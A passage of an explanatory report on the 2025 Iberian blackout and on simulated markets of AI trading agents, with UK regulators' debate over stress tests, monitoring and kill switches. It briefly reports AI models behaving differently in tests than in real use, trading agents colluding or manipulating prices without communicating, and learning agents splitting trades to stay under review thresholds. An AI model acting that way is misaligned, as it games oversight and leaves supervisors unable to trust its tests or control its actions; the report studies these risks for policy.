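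The panel had no mandate to assign liability. It found that some conventional plants had not supplied the required reactive power for the mandatory 75% of the time, and that the rules set no financial penalty for this. It also criticised the fixed ratio for renewable plants, the manual reactors and Spain's wide voltage range. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the final report appeared, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

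The evidence supports shared responsibility. Red Eléctrica chose to run too few voltage-controlling plants, which left too little reserve, and plants that disconnected early used up that reserve faster. But renewable plants that kept a fixed ratio were obeying the law, and even perfect compliance would have left a margin of 5 kV at most. The blackout resulted from the way parts of the system interacted, and was made worse by parts that did not work as they should have.

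### Recommendations and what had changed by late 2026

Many of the panel's recommendations would automate decisions that must be made quickly. The panel wants generators to adjust to the voltage automatically wherever possible, and grid operators to automate their shunt reactors. It wants emergency schemes to respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency. It also recommends that Spain keep its grid below 420 kV, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kV.

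To improve what operators can see, the panel also recommends a live display of the remaining reactive-power reserve, more phasor measurement units to locate oscillations, and checks of plants' protection settings. It wants every unexpected disconnection to be investigated routinely, even on an ordinary day. This slower form of monitoring could have found plants with poor protection settings months before the blackout. All the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel will not monitor whether anyone follows them.

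On 12 June 2025, Spain updated the procedure that had kept renewable plants out of voltage control, according to trade associations quoted by Strategic Energy. The benefit depends on how many plants have since changed their controls.

Red Eléctrica has applied stricter safety standards since the grid recovered, and it relied heavily on gas plants to keep the grid stable. A permanent precaution like this makes sense when warnings are poor and failure is ruinous, but it was expensive. In November 2026 the CNMC cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing forecasting errors as well as the jump in gas use (Economía Digital, *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas*, 2026). An operator that loses money for being cautious may be less cautious next time, though it is hard to tell how much of the cut was for caution and how much for forecasting errors.

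Penalties for the blackout have come slowly. In June 2026, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million. The CNMC had worked out its first proposed fines by 3 December, but these are for minor breaches, with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the three cases the CNMC classes as very serious include ones against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

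Preparation for another blackout is also incomplete. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed in 2025, and neighbouring areas had to supply the power instead. The panel recommended realistic restart tests every three years. In October 2026 the CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The same month the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to submit its plan for electricity crises, which had been due on 5 January (El Español, 2026, *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación*).

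## Simulated markets run by AI agents

Researchers can crash a simulated market hundreds of times under identical conditions to find out whether a different alarm would have helped, which is impossible with a real event such as the blackout in Spain. They can also record every decision the AI agents make, including those that no exchange or supervisor would normally see. Most of these experiments were designed to explain why agents fail together, and only a few have tested a warning signal or a trading halt.

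### Leaving a fund before the others do

In the simplest experiment, AI agents decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two kinds of agent. Q-learning agents start with no knowledge of the rules and learn by trial and error from their payoffs. Large language models read a description of the rules and reason about what to do.

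The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can leave early. An investor who leaves gets 1. An investor who stays gets

*payoff = (50 − 1.25 × W) / (50 − W) × 2θ*

where *W* is the number who leave and *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. The 1.25 is there because the fund must sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash. With *θ* at 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if everyone else stays, exactly 1 if 20 others leave and 0.79 if all 29 others leave. Below 0.5 it is best to leave whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 it is best to stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

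After 500,000 training episodes, the Q-learning agents all left when *θ* was below 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then added default risk by making *θ* the probability that the fund pays out at all. If it defaulted, those who stayed got nothing. Average payoffs were the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages would behave the same way. But the Q-learning agents now left even when staying was clearly better.

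Their learning rule explains why. After each episode, an agent updates its estimate of what its latest action is worth:

*new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff*

At a *θ* of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row cut the agent's estimate to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving, so it leaves. Such a streak is almost bound to occur in a long enough training run. The agent's departure lowers the payoff for those who stay, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it rarely discovers its mistake. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a stove once and then avoided even cold ones.

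The failure could follow a long calm. With *θ* at 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, then drifted back to leaving, and they did so sooner if they gave more weight to recent payoffs. A count of withdrawals during the calm would have been very low. The agents' internal estimates might have given an earlier signal, but Anand and colleagues did not test them as an alarm. The timing is measured in training episodes, which have no equivalent in days or hours.

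The language model, DeepSeek's R1, compared average payoffs and almost ignored default risk. Its weakness appeared in the middle range of *θ*, where agents with identical instructions disagreed. At a *θ* of 0.55, agents that expected the others to cooperate stayed, while those that expected caution or planned for the worst left. They calculated the break-even number of departures almost perfectly, so they differed only in what they expected the others to do. When each agent instead received its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*, they all adopted the same kind of rule and behaved much as theory predicts.

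In *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), Kazinnik writes that language models offer more stability but less predictability. Even a supervisor who knew *θ* exactly could not have predicted how many agents would leave. The agents also decided only once, so no warning signal could build beforehand. Their written reasoning revealed expectations that closely matched their decisions, but to use it as a warning, a supervisor would have to read it before the orders went out.

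### Bank runs that last several rounds

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) used longer games. In one, fifteen depositors decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that must sell assets at a discount once its cash runs out. In another, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later than its debts. Each game used one of seven language models. When the agents could not make agreements, 77% of the bank-run games and 83% of the loan games ended in failure, although the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had stayed.

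Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software then drew the action at random, so the researchers could measure nervousness before any money moved. The average probability climbed towards 53% in games without agreements. When depositors could form a coalition and promise to stay, it remained near 20%, even among those who had not joined.

The promises were an early sign of the outcome. When agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. An alarm triggered by commitments of 10% or less would therefore have been right 63% of the time. However, failure was common in these games, and the researchers had deliberately set the finances so that the outcome was uncertain. Real banks rarely fail, so most such alarms would probably be false.

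There was also little time to act on the signal. In the loan games without agreements, 26 of the 29 failures came before the borrower's first assets matured. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Ruaño and Rajan, 2026) found in a similar simulation that runs were more likely and faster when depositors had more connections with one another. A supervisor could measure those connections in a calm year, but a fast alarm would leave the least time to act where depositors are most connected.

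### A crash four minutes after a headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested trading halts directly. They first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in a company after an unsourced report that it was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Nearly all the orders were for all 300 shares.

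Agents with these measured habits then traded a single share with a true value of $100 in a simulated market. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, matching the delay measured in a popular open-source trading system. The false report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% of runs with 200.

In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 until their orders arrived four minutes after the headline. It then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The price therefore gave no warning. The headline was a useful warning only to someone who knew how many agents would read it and sell, which is much like knowing the ten funds' selling rules.

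| Response to the false report | Average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
| American price band for single shares | 8.2% |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' new orders after an unusually sharp one-minute fall | 1.1% |
| Agents ignore reports that no second source confirms | 0.1% |

The price band never triggered a pause in these runs because the orders arrived gradually enough for the band to fall along with the price. The freeze worked because it compared the fall with normal one-minute movements and did not wait for a language model to respond.

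Even in an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes each, the Gemini freezes would take up as much as 24 minutes of every calm hour. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5. False alarms may be more common in real markets, where large price moves happen more often than in the simulation's bell-shaped noise.

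The choice of response mattered as much as the speed. When agents sold automatically after a 3% loss instead of stopping trading, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% limit.

### Watching decisions instead of prices

A monitor with access to the agents' decisions could look for herding before prices move. *GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) links any two traders who have made the same choice (buy, hold or sell) in more than half of the last 100 steps. As herding develops, linked traders are increasingly linked to the same other traders. The indicator measures this overlap and raises an alarm when the excess over its normal level, added up over time, passes a threshold.

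The main test used an established market model with 66 traders who partly copy their neighbours. At a sensitive setting, which produced more false alarms, the indicator gave an alarm a median of 272 steps before herding set in. At a stricter setting, it was still 40 steps ahead of similar measures based on prices, in runs where both gave an alarm. A second detector, which looks for links between separate groups, caught 65% of the herding runs.

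A step has no fixed length in minutes, so these lead times can't be compared with the time a regulator needs. The method also needs every trader's latest actions, which outsiders cannot see. Yang and colleagues suggest using large funds' quarterly reports instead, but these would be far too slow for a crash like the one in 2010.

Researchers can measure how similarly models behave before the models trade. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models 64 market situations and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The more capable two models were, the more their remaining behaviour agreed. Similarity alone is a poor warning indicator, though, because its effect depends on the information the agents receive. Adding more agents with accurate information brought prices closer to true value,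 but when all the agents read the same false commentary, pricing errors in a market made up entirely of them were five to seven times those in a market of random traders.

### AI-managed household portfolios

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage the savings of millions of households. The advisers follow fixed rules, but Kohli used measurements by Ross and colleagues to set how much their opinions agree. The underlying share returns come from random stretches of real data for 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022.

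Each simulated day, an agent forms a view of the 20 shares, checks the client's risk and trades. It updates the target portfolio only when the client starts a conversation, which happens more often after large market moves. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises. Three in ten halve their holdings after a 15% loss and buy back after a partial recovery. The agents' trades then move prices by an amount that grows with the square root of their outstanding orders.

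A simplified version shows how such selling can feed on itself. An initial price fall is multiplied by 1/(1 − *κ*), the same formula as for the cryptocurrency cascade of October 2025, where

*κ = (share of agents' money under a selling rule × sales per unit of price fall × price impact × agents' share of the market) / market depth*

If *κ* is 0.4 when agents manage 10% of the market, a 3% fall becomes 5%. Doubling their share to 20% raises *κ* to 0.8, and the same fall becomes 15%. At a 25% share, *κ* reaches 1 and the selling never stops. The effect is weaker in the full model because each extra order moves the price less than the one before, and Kohli found no such threshold for shares of up to 15%.

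Kohli measures the danger by the size of the five-day falls that agents cause. When agents managed 1% of the market, they caused a fall of at least 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Annual volatility hardly changed, at 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with a 15% share, so a supervisor who watched volatility would have missed the problem. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened the 39.7% fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the total fall slightly smaller.

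Spreading clients across more AI providers did not reduce these market-wide falls, because they came from risk rules that made all the agents sell at once. Disagreement among agents about which shares to own mostly moves money between shares. Having more providers did help when a single provider failed. False information that reached only one provider's agents did over five times as much damage when that provider was dominant as when ten providers split the clients equally.

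### How well the fragility index predicted losses

Kohli's index combines three quantities that a supervisor could estimate without seeing any client's account:

*fragility index = 10,000 × price impact × market volatility × √(variability of agents' total net trading) / (1 − κ)*

The supervisor would estimate *κ* from how strongly prices respond to the agents' trading and how strongly the agents trade after the previous day's price change.

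To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with different settings for five years each. The index came from the first half of each run, and the target was the extreme loss measure in the second half. The table shows how much of the variation each measure explained, on a logarithmic scale, in 80 economies that Kohli had not used to fit the forecasts:

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
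| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without *κ* | 56% |
| Variability of agents' trading alone | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Similarity of agents' views | 12% |
| Concentration among AI providers | None |

The average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large relative to a median loss of 0.87%. Leaving out *κ*, the estimate of how much selling causes further selling, made no difference in these economies. Kohli expects *κ* to matter only near the breaking point.

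Each economy kept the same settings for all five years. The test therefore shows that the index can be used to distinguish a fragile market from a sturdier one, but not that it rises before a crash. Like the credit-to-GDP gap, it is a slow indicator of vulnerability and does not show when a crash will happen.

Kohli says the conversion from index to losses depends on the model's price-impact rule and the range of economies tested, and will need to be re-estimated once there is real data on agents' trading. The index also does not measure crowding in individual shares. The model leaves out bonds and other less liquid assets, as well as investors who might anticipate the agents' sales and cushion or worsen their effect.

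### A circuit breaker that keeps client data private

Kohli's circuit breaker responds to the agents' trading instead of the price. When their total net trading passes 20% of normal daily volume, the breaker caps it at 10%. This reduced the extreme loss measure by 35%, but the cap applied on 14.6% of days. A tighter version reduced the measure by 59% but applied on more than half of all days. The original breaker worked best when combined with trades spread over five days and risk rules that varied between clients, which reduced the loss measure by 63% with the cap applying on only 0.7% of days.

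Running the breaker requires knowing only the total trading across competing platforms, which cannot share their clients' records. In Kohli's solution, each platform adds up its own clients' trades, and a technique called secure aggregation combines these totals without revealing any of them. Random noise added to the result hides any one client's contribution.

The same method can measure how far clients act as a herd, once each platform has scaled every client's trades to a typical size of 1:

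*effective number of independent investors = (number of clients)² / average of (total trading)²*

When 100 clients trade independently, their purchases and sales largely cancel, leaving a net total that is typically about 10, which corresponds to 100 effective investors. If all 100 make the same trade, the total is 100, which corresponds to one effective investor. Herding is easier to measure in large populations because the total from a herd grows with the number of clients, while the noise needed for privacy does not.

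With 10 million clients, the private breaker reduced the loss measure by 41%, exactly as much as a breaker with perfect information in the same runs. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise raised the share of days with a cap by 23.4 percentage points, and the reduction in the loss measure shrank to 24%. The simulation runs in daily steps. In a crash that lasts minutes, the platforms would have to combine their totals within seconds, which Kohli did not test.

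### Project Logos

Central banks are building a simulated market of their own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched on 4 June with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules. The BIS Innovation Hub's London and Eurosystem centres are running it. A BIS poster lists five aims, including finding what makes agents act alike, examining whether they amplify stress and exploring interventions. Breeden (2026) says in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that the work could also help show whether agents need safeguards similar to circuit breakers.

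The BIS project page lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. None of the project's five aims is to measure how early a warning signal appears, but the partners could measure this with the same simulations if they record the agents' decisions as well as prices.

### How far simulated warning times apply to real markets

A simulation can include the quiet periods that studies of famous crashes leave out. Wang and Saxena could run the same market with and without a halt, using identical random shocks, and count how often the halt occurred unnecessarily.

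The warning time, however, depends partly on how often the experimenter lets the agents decide. When Wang and Saxena had DeepSeek agents decide every minute instead of every four, a crash started by another seller deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. When each agent instead had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the false headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%.

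Results also depend on the choice and mix of agents. In the games by Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek's model survived all five bank runs without agreements but failed all five loan games. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different language models behaved very differently in the same simple asset market, and suggests that calm results in earlier experiments may reflect too narrow a choice of agents. In Wang and Saxena's market of 200 DeepSeek agents, giving the agents five investor personalities cut crashes from 92% of headline runs to 4%, but with 400 agents the market still crashed every time.

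The experimenter also sets the incentives, sometimes unintentionally. Anand and colleagues found that their language-model investors were more willing to stay when the instructions described an abstract choice instead of a fund. In the two tests of trading halts, the agents did not know that a halt might come, so those tests cannot detect a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. This effect may have hastened China's second closures in 2016.

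*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and notes the lack of studies on how large numbers of agents affect a market. Real trading has so far provided little evidence for testing these hypotheses because, according to Breeden, firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

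## What authorities and researchers propose for AI agents

British authorities are planning for failures among AI agents while few financial firms let agents trade or make payments on their own. Members of Parliament want the authorities to run stress tests designed for AI. The Bank of England prefers a mix of scenarios, simulations and monitoring, and has raised the possibility of emergency halts.

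### How much freedom firms give their agents

The most recent figures come from a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of firms and markets. They published it in October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Four fifths of those 105 had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Most of the agents had little freedom to act:

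| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some independence, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, or expected to in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

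These percentages are shares of firms, not of the money their agents control, and the firms reported on themselves. The survey also covers only firms that the two authorities regulate. Most of the funds at the centre of the 2022 British bond crisis were based abroad and outside the Bank's supervision, so a survey like this one could miss the agents that matter most.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, judged in November 2026 that firms still made limited use of agents in systemically important functions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee expects wider use to speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended, which makes it an interaction failure. The Bank's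 *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

### The dispute over stress tests

Parliament's Treasury Committee examined AI in finance for about a year. It concluded that the authorities were exposing the public and the financial system to "potentially serious harm", Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*. The committee told the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI.

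Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April 2026 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, which would feed into its broader stress tests, and adding AI to its tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and breakdowns. It was also working with other authorities on simulations of herding, which became Project Logos.

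Breeden did not promise a separate stress test for AI agents. That matters because AI could cause several unrelated kinds of shock. If shares in AI companies fell by half, a bank would need to know how much it had lent to those companies and their investors. A scenario built for that shock would be of little help if thousands of agents sold government bonds after reading the same false report, because the bank would then need to know who else was selling and how far prices would fall.

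The Bank already has a suitable method for the second in its system-wide exercise, in which firms respond to one another's reactions in successive rounds. To test agents, firms could run them through each round instead of asking managers to predict how the agents would behave. That would be faster and possibly more accurate, and it would allow many scenarios instead of one.

In her June speech, Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. This would weaken a stress test of AI agents more than a test of people. An agent that holds its bonds in a test but sells them in a real crisis would make the system look safer than it is. Live monitoring records what agents do with real money, but it can record a dangerous reaction only after it has begun.

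Test results would also go out of date quickly. Breeden noted that by 2024 the length of software tasks that the best models could complete was doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a test that took a year. Firms may also switch models or change an agent's instructions during that year. A yearly exercise could still show whether the market has enough buyers to absorb a wave of selling, because that depends less on the details of any one agent. Tests of particular agents would have to be much more frequent.

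The Bank's position has shifted since the dispute began. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets and that its job for the moment was to monitor (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The following June, Breeden said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described this as a possible change of course for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

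The MPs have the better argument on one point, because much of the activity Breeden listed in April consists of surveys, roundtables and expert groups. These can show that firms are adopting agents, but not what would happen if the agents all sold at once. The Bank's simulations address that question, but with agents built for research, and nobody yet knows how closely these resemble the agents firms will use. A test using the firms' own agents would help reduce that uncertainty.

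### Measuring adoption

The surveys are still useful as slow indicators. The Bank and the FCA run theirs every two years and ask about plans for the next 12 months. The October 2026 survey therefore covers plans up to October 2027, and the next is due in 2028. If firms began to let agents trade in November 2027 without having planned it a year earlier, the survey might not show this for almost a year. An annual survey with the same question would avoid this gap, provided firms knew their plans. The Bank also talks to firms between surveys, including some it does not regulate, so it may learn of a sudden change sooner.

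Authorities are also trying to find out which suppliers firms share. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities in October 2025. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网.

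A count of shared suppliers would be most useful for predicting the effects of an outage or a faulty update. It may be much less useful for predicting herding, because agents from different suppliers can still sell at the same time if they follow similar risk rules, as they did in Kohli's simulations. A survey aimed at herding would need to record the loss or level of volatility at which each firm's agents start to sell, and how much money those rules cover.

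Britain has rules that could give regulators more information about suppliers. Since November 2024, the Bank and the FCA have had a regime for overseeing "critical third parties", companies whose failure could disrupt the financial system. It covers only companies the Treasury designates. The MPs wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The Treasury had designated no companies by December 2025, and Breeden wrote in April 2026 that its officials were still gathering evidence.

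### What a live monitor would have to record

Live monitoring of agents would have to start inside firms, because a regulator cannot collect live data that a firm does not record. Many firms are not ready for this. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 firms had policies or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

The Financial Policy Committee's discussion of agents suggests that firms will need to record, at a minimum, which system started a transaction, which customer or organisation it represented, and what authority it had. These records would help settle who must pay when an agent makes a mistake. To detect herding, a monitor would also need the model and version behind each decision, the information that prompted it, and the amount the agent still intends to trade.

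If ten firms each sold £10 million of the same bond within a minute, a supervisor who had only prices and orders would see £100 million of selling and a falling price. The fuller record might also show that eight of the orders came from agents that used the same model and had read the same unconfirmed report, and that those agents planned to sell another £400 million. The supervisor would then know about the further selling before it happened, and might be able to stop it.

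Existing records arrive soon enough for an investigation but much too late to detect a crash as it happens. Under rules inherited from the EU, British firms must identify the algorithm responsible for a trade in their reports to the FCA, but the reports aren't due until the end of the next working day.

No single organisation has a full view of the agents or the power to stop all of them:

| Organisation | What it could see | What it would miss | What it could stop |
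|---|---|---|---|
| Financial firm | Its own agents' instructions, decisions and orders | Other firms' agents | Its own agents |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | The reasons for an order, and trading elsewhere | Trading on its own market |
| AI supplier | Requests to models that it runs for customers | Most customers' holdings, and models that customers run themselves | Access to its models |
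| Financial authority | Data from many firms, once they report it | Unreported activity and firms outside its reach | Whatever the law allows |

Interaction failures would develop in the gaps between these organisations. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI in retail finance, considers what happens when AI moves from giving advice to taking action. The law firm A&O Shearman, summarising the review, explains that interactions between agents at different firms could then spread a failure rapidly through the system. Firms might refuse to share the necessary records because these would reveal their trading strategies. Kohli's method of adding up trades without revealing any client's share could partly overcome that objection, but it would not show which information had prompted the trades.

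### Links that nobody can see

Danielsson, the economist who criticised the ECB's stress index, warns that the links between AI systems may be invisible in real time. Banks that lend to each other have contracts, so an examiner can map who owes what to whom. But two trading agents can affect each other without any contract or message. If one has learned to sell when the price falls in a certain way, and the other's sales produce that kind of fall, they are connected. The agents' owners may not know this, and the connection may disappear when either agent changes.

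凤凰网 describes simulation research at the Wharton School in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to one another's trades. A monitor that searched their messages for an agreement would have missed this coordination.

However, a link that leaves no trace in messages may show up in behaviour, as herding did in the GeomHerd simulations, if a monitor has every trader's recent actions. Danielsson's argument is therefore strongest where no monitor can observe activity across firms, or where links form and disappear before anyone has collected enough data to detect them. Better access would solve the first problem but not the second.

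In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from outside finance, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are concerned that many specialised agents could together acquire abilities that none has alone. They propose that agents deal with one another in controlled markets that keep auditable records, and that overseers track the network of agents in real time. This approach is appealing because the market's designer can require records from the start, whereas a financial regulator has to obtain them from many separate firms.

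They also warn that fixed thresholds encourage owners and agents to adapt to them. If a rule triggers a review whenever an agent trades more than £1 million in a minute, an owner can divide the work between two agents that trade £600,000 each, and a learning agent might discover the same tactic without being told to evade the rule. Adding up trades by owner would catch this, but it would not catch agents with different owners that have all learned to stop just below the limit. Overseers could vary the threshold or keep it secret, but honest firms would then be less sure what to expect and might sell early for fear of an unpredictable halt.

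### Who could stop the agents

Algorithmic trading rules already require British firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and exchanges can pause their own markets. An emergency stop for AI agents across firms is still an idea. In her June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches in case faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Three months later Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the FSB, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

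The usual chain of official contacts would be too slow to operate such a switch. Hall told MPs that if the Bank saw a problem, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators, according to Commons. That order suits a weakness that builds up over months, but in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the agents' orders arrived four minutes after a false headline. If a supervisor needed one minute to notice the headline, one to confirm that many agents were reading it and five to reach the firms, the crash would be over before the supervisor had contacted them all. Trading would have to be stopped by an automatic rule, or by one person who needed nobody else's consent.

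Stopping only the agents could also backfire. In the flash crash of 2010, many automated traders withdrew and some shares then traded at one cent. If agents placed most of the buy orders in a future market, switching them off would remove those orders along with the sell orders. Cutting off access to a model could leave an agent halfway through a set of trades, with a risky position and no means of closing it. A general pause avoids the first problem because nobody can sell during it, and the exchange does not have to identify which orders came from AI. But it interrupts everyone, and it works only if it covers every market where the agents can sell.

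Payments would be harder to halt than trading, since people need their money every day. Suppose agents control £20 billion of a bank's deposits and check once an hour for a safer account. After a rumour, the whole £20 billion could leave within an hour. If the bank reported withdrawals to its supervisor hourly and the supervisor waited for a second report, the warning would come too late. With a report every minute, confirmation would take about two minutes, leaving 58 to respond. That is enough time to draw on a loan already arranged with the central bank, but probably not enough to arrange one. Some financial institutions have taken a simpler precaution and restricted third parties' automated access to customer accounts, as Business Quarter reports, though this also blocks harmless agents.

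### A faster official response

Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann propose that authorities decide faster. They want central banks to have their own AI systems, connected directly to those of financial firms, and lending facilities that start automatically in a crisis.

Direct connections between a central bank's system and firms' AI agents could bring stress tests closer to live monitoring. The system could ask each firm's agents what they would do if bond prices fell by 3%, add up the answers and repeat the exercise several times a day. Grid operators do much the same when they use current readings to simulate the effects of a line failure. The agents' answers might not match how they would act in a real fall, so the central bank would need to compare them with what the agents did after real price moves. Firms would also have to trust the central bank with information about how they intended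 to trade.

An automatic lending facility would remove most of the time authorities need to decide and act. In 2022 the Bank of England had to design its bond purchases overnight, which was just fast enough. If AI agents had compressed the same selling into two hours, a facility with its terms, collateral and trigger agreed in advance might have been the only official response to arrive in time. False alarms would do relatively little harm if the loans were short-term, well secured and more expensive than normal borrowing.

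The main objection is that investors who expect a rescue may borrow more, making a rescue more likely to be needed. They may also learn to profit from a known trigger. A trader who knew that lending would begin after a 5% fall could buy after a 4.9% fall and then sell to the borrowers rescued by the new money. Higher charges and stricter limits on borrowing beforehand would reduce both problems, but neither would work well unless authorities knew how much risk the agents were taking.

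Breeden has suggested that AI could help central banks obtain that knowledge by building a "digital twin", a model of the financial system that simulates how its participants interact. Central banks could rerun the twin with new data whenever markets moved, and could test a trading halt or a lending facility on it before using either in real markets. But if the twin relied on quarterly reports from hedge funds, its warnings could be weeks out of date.
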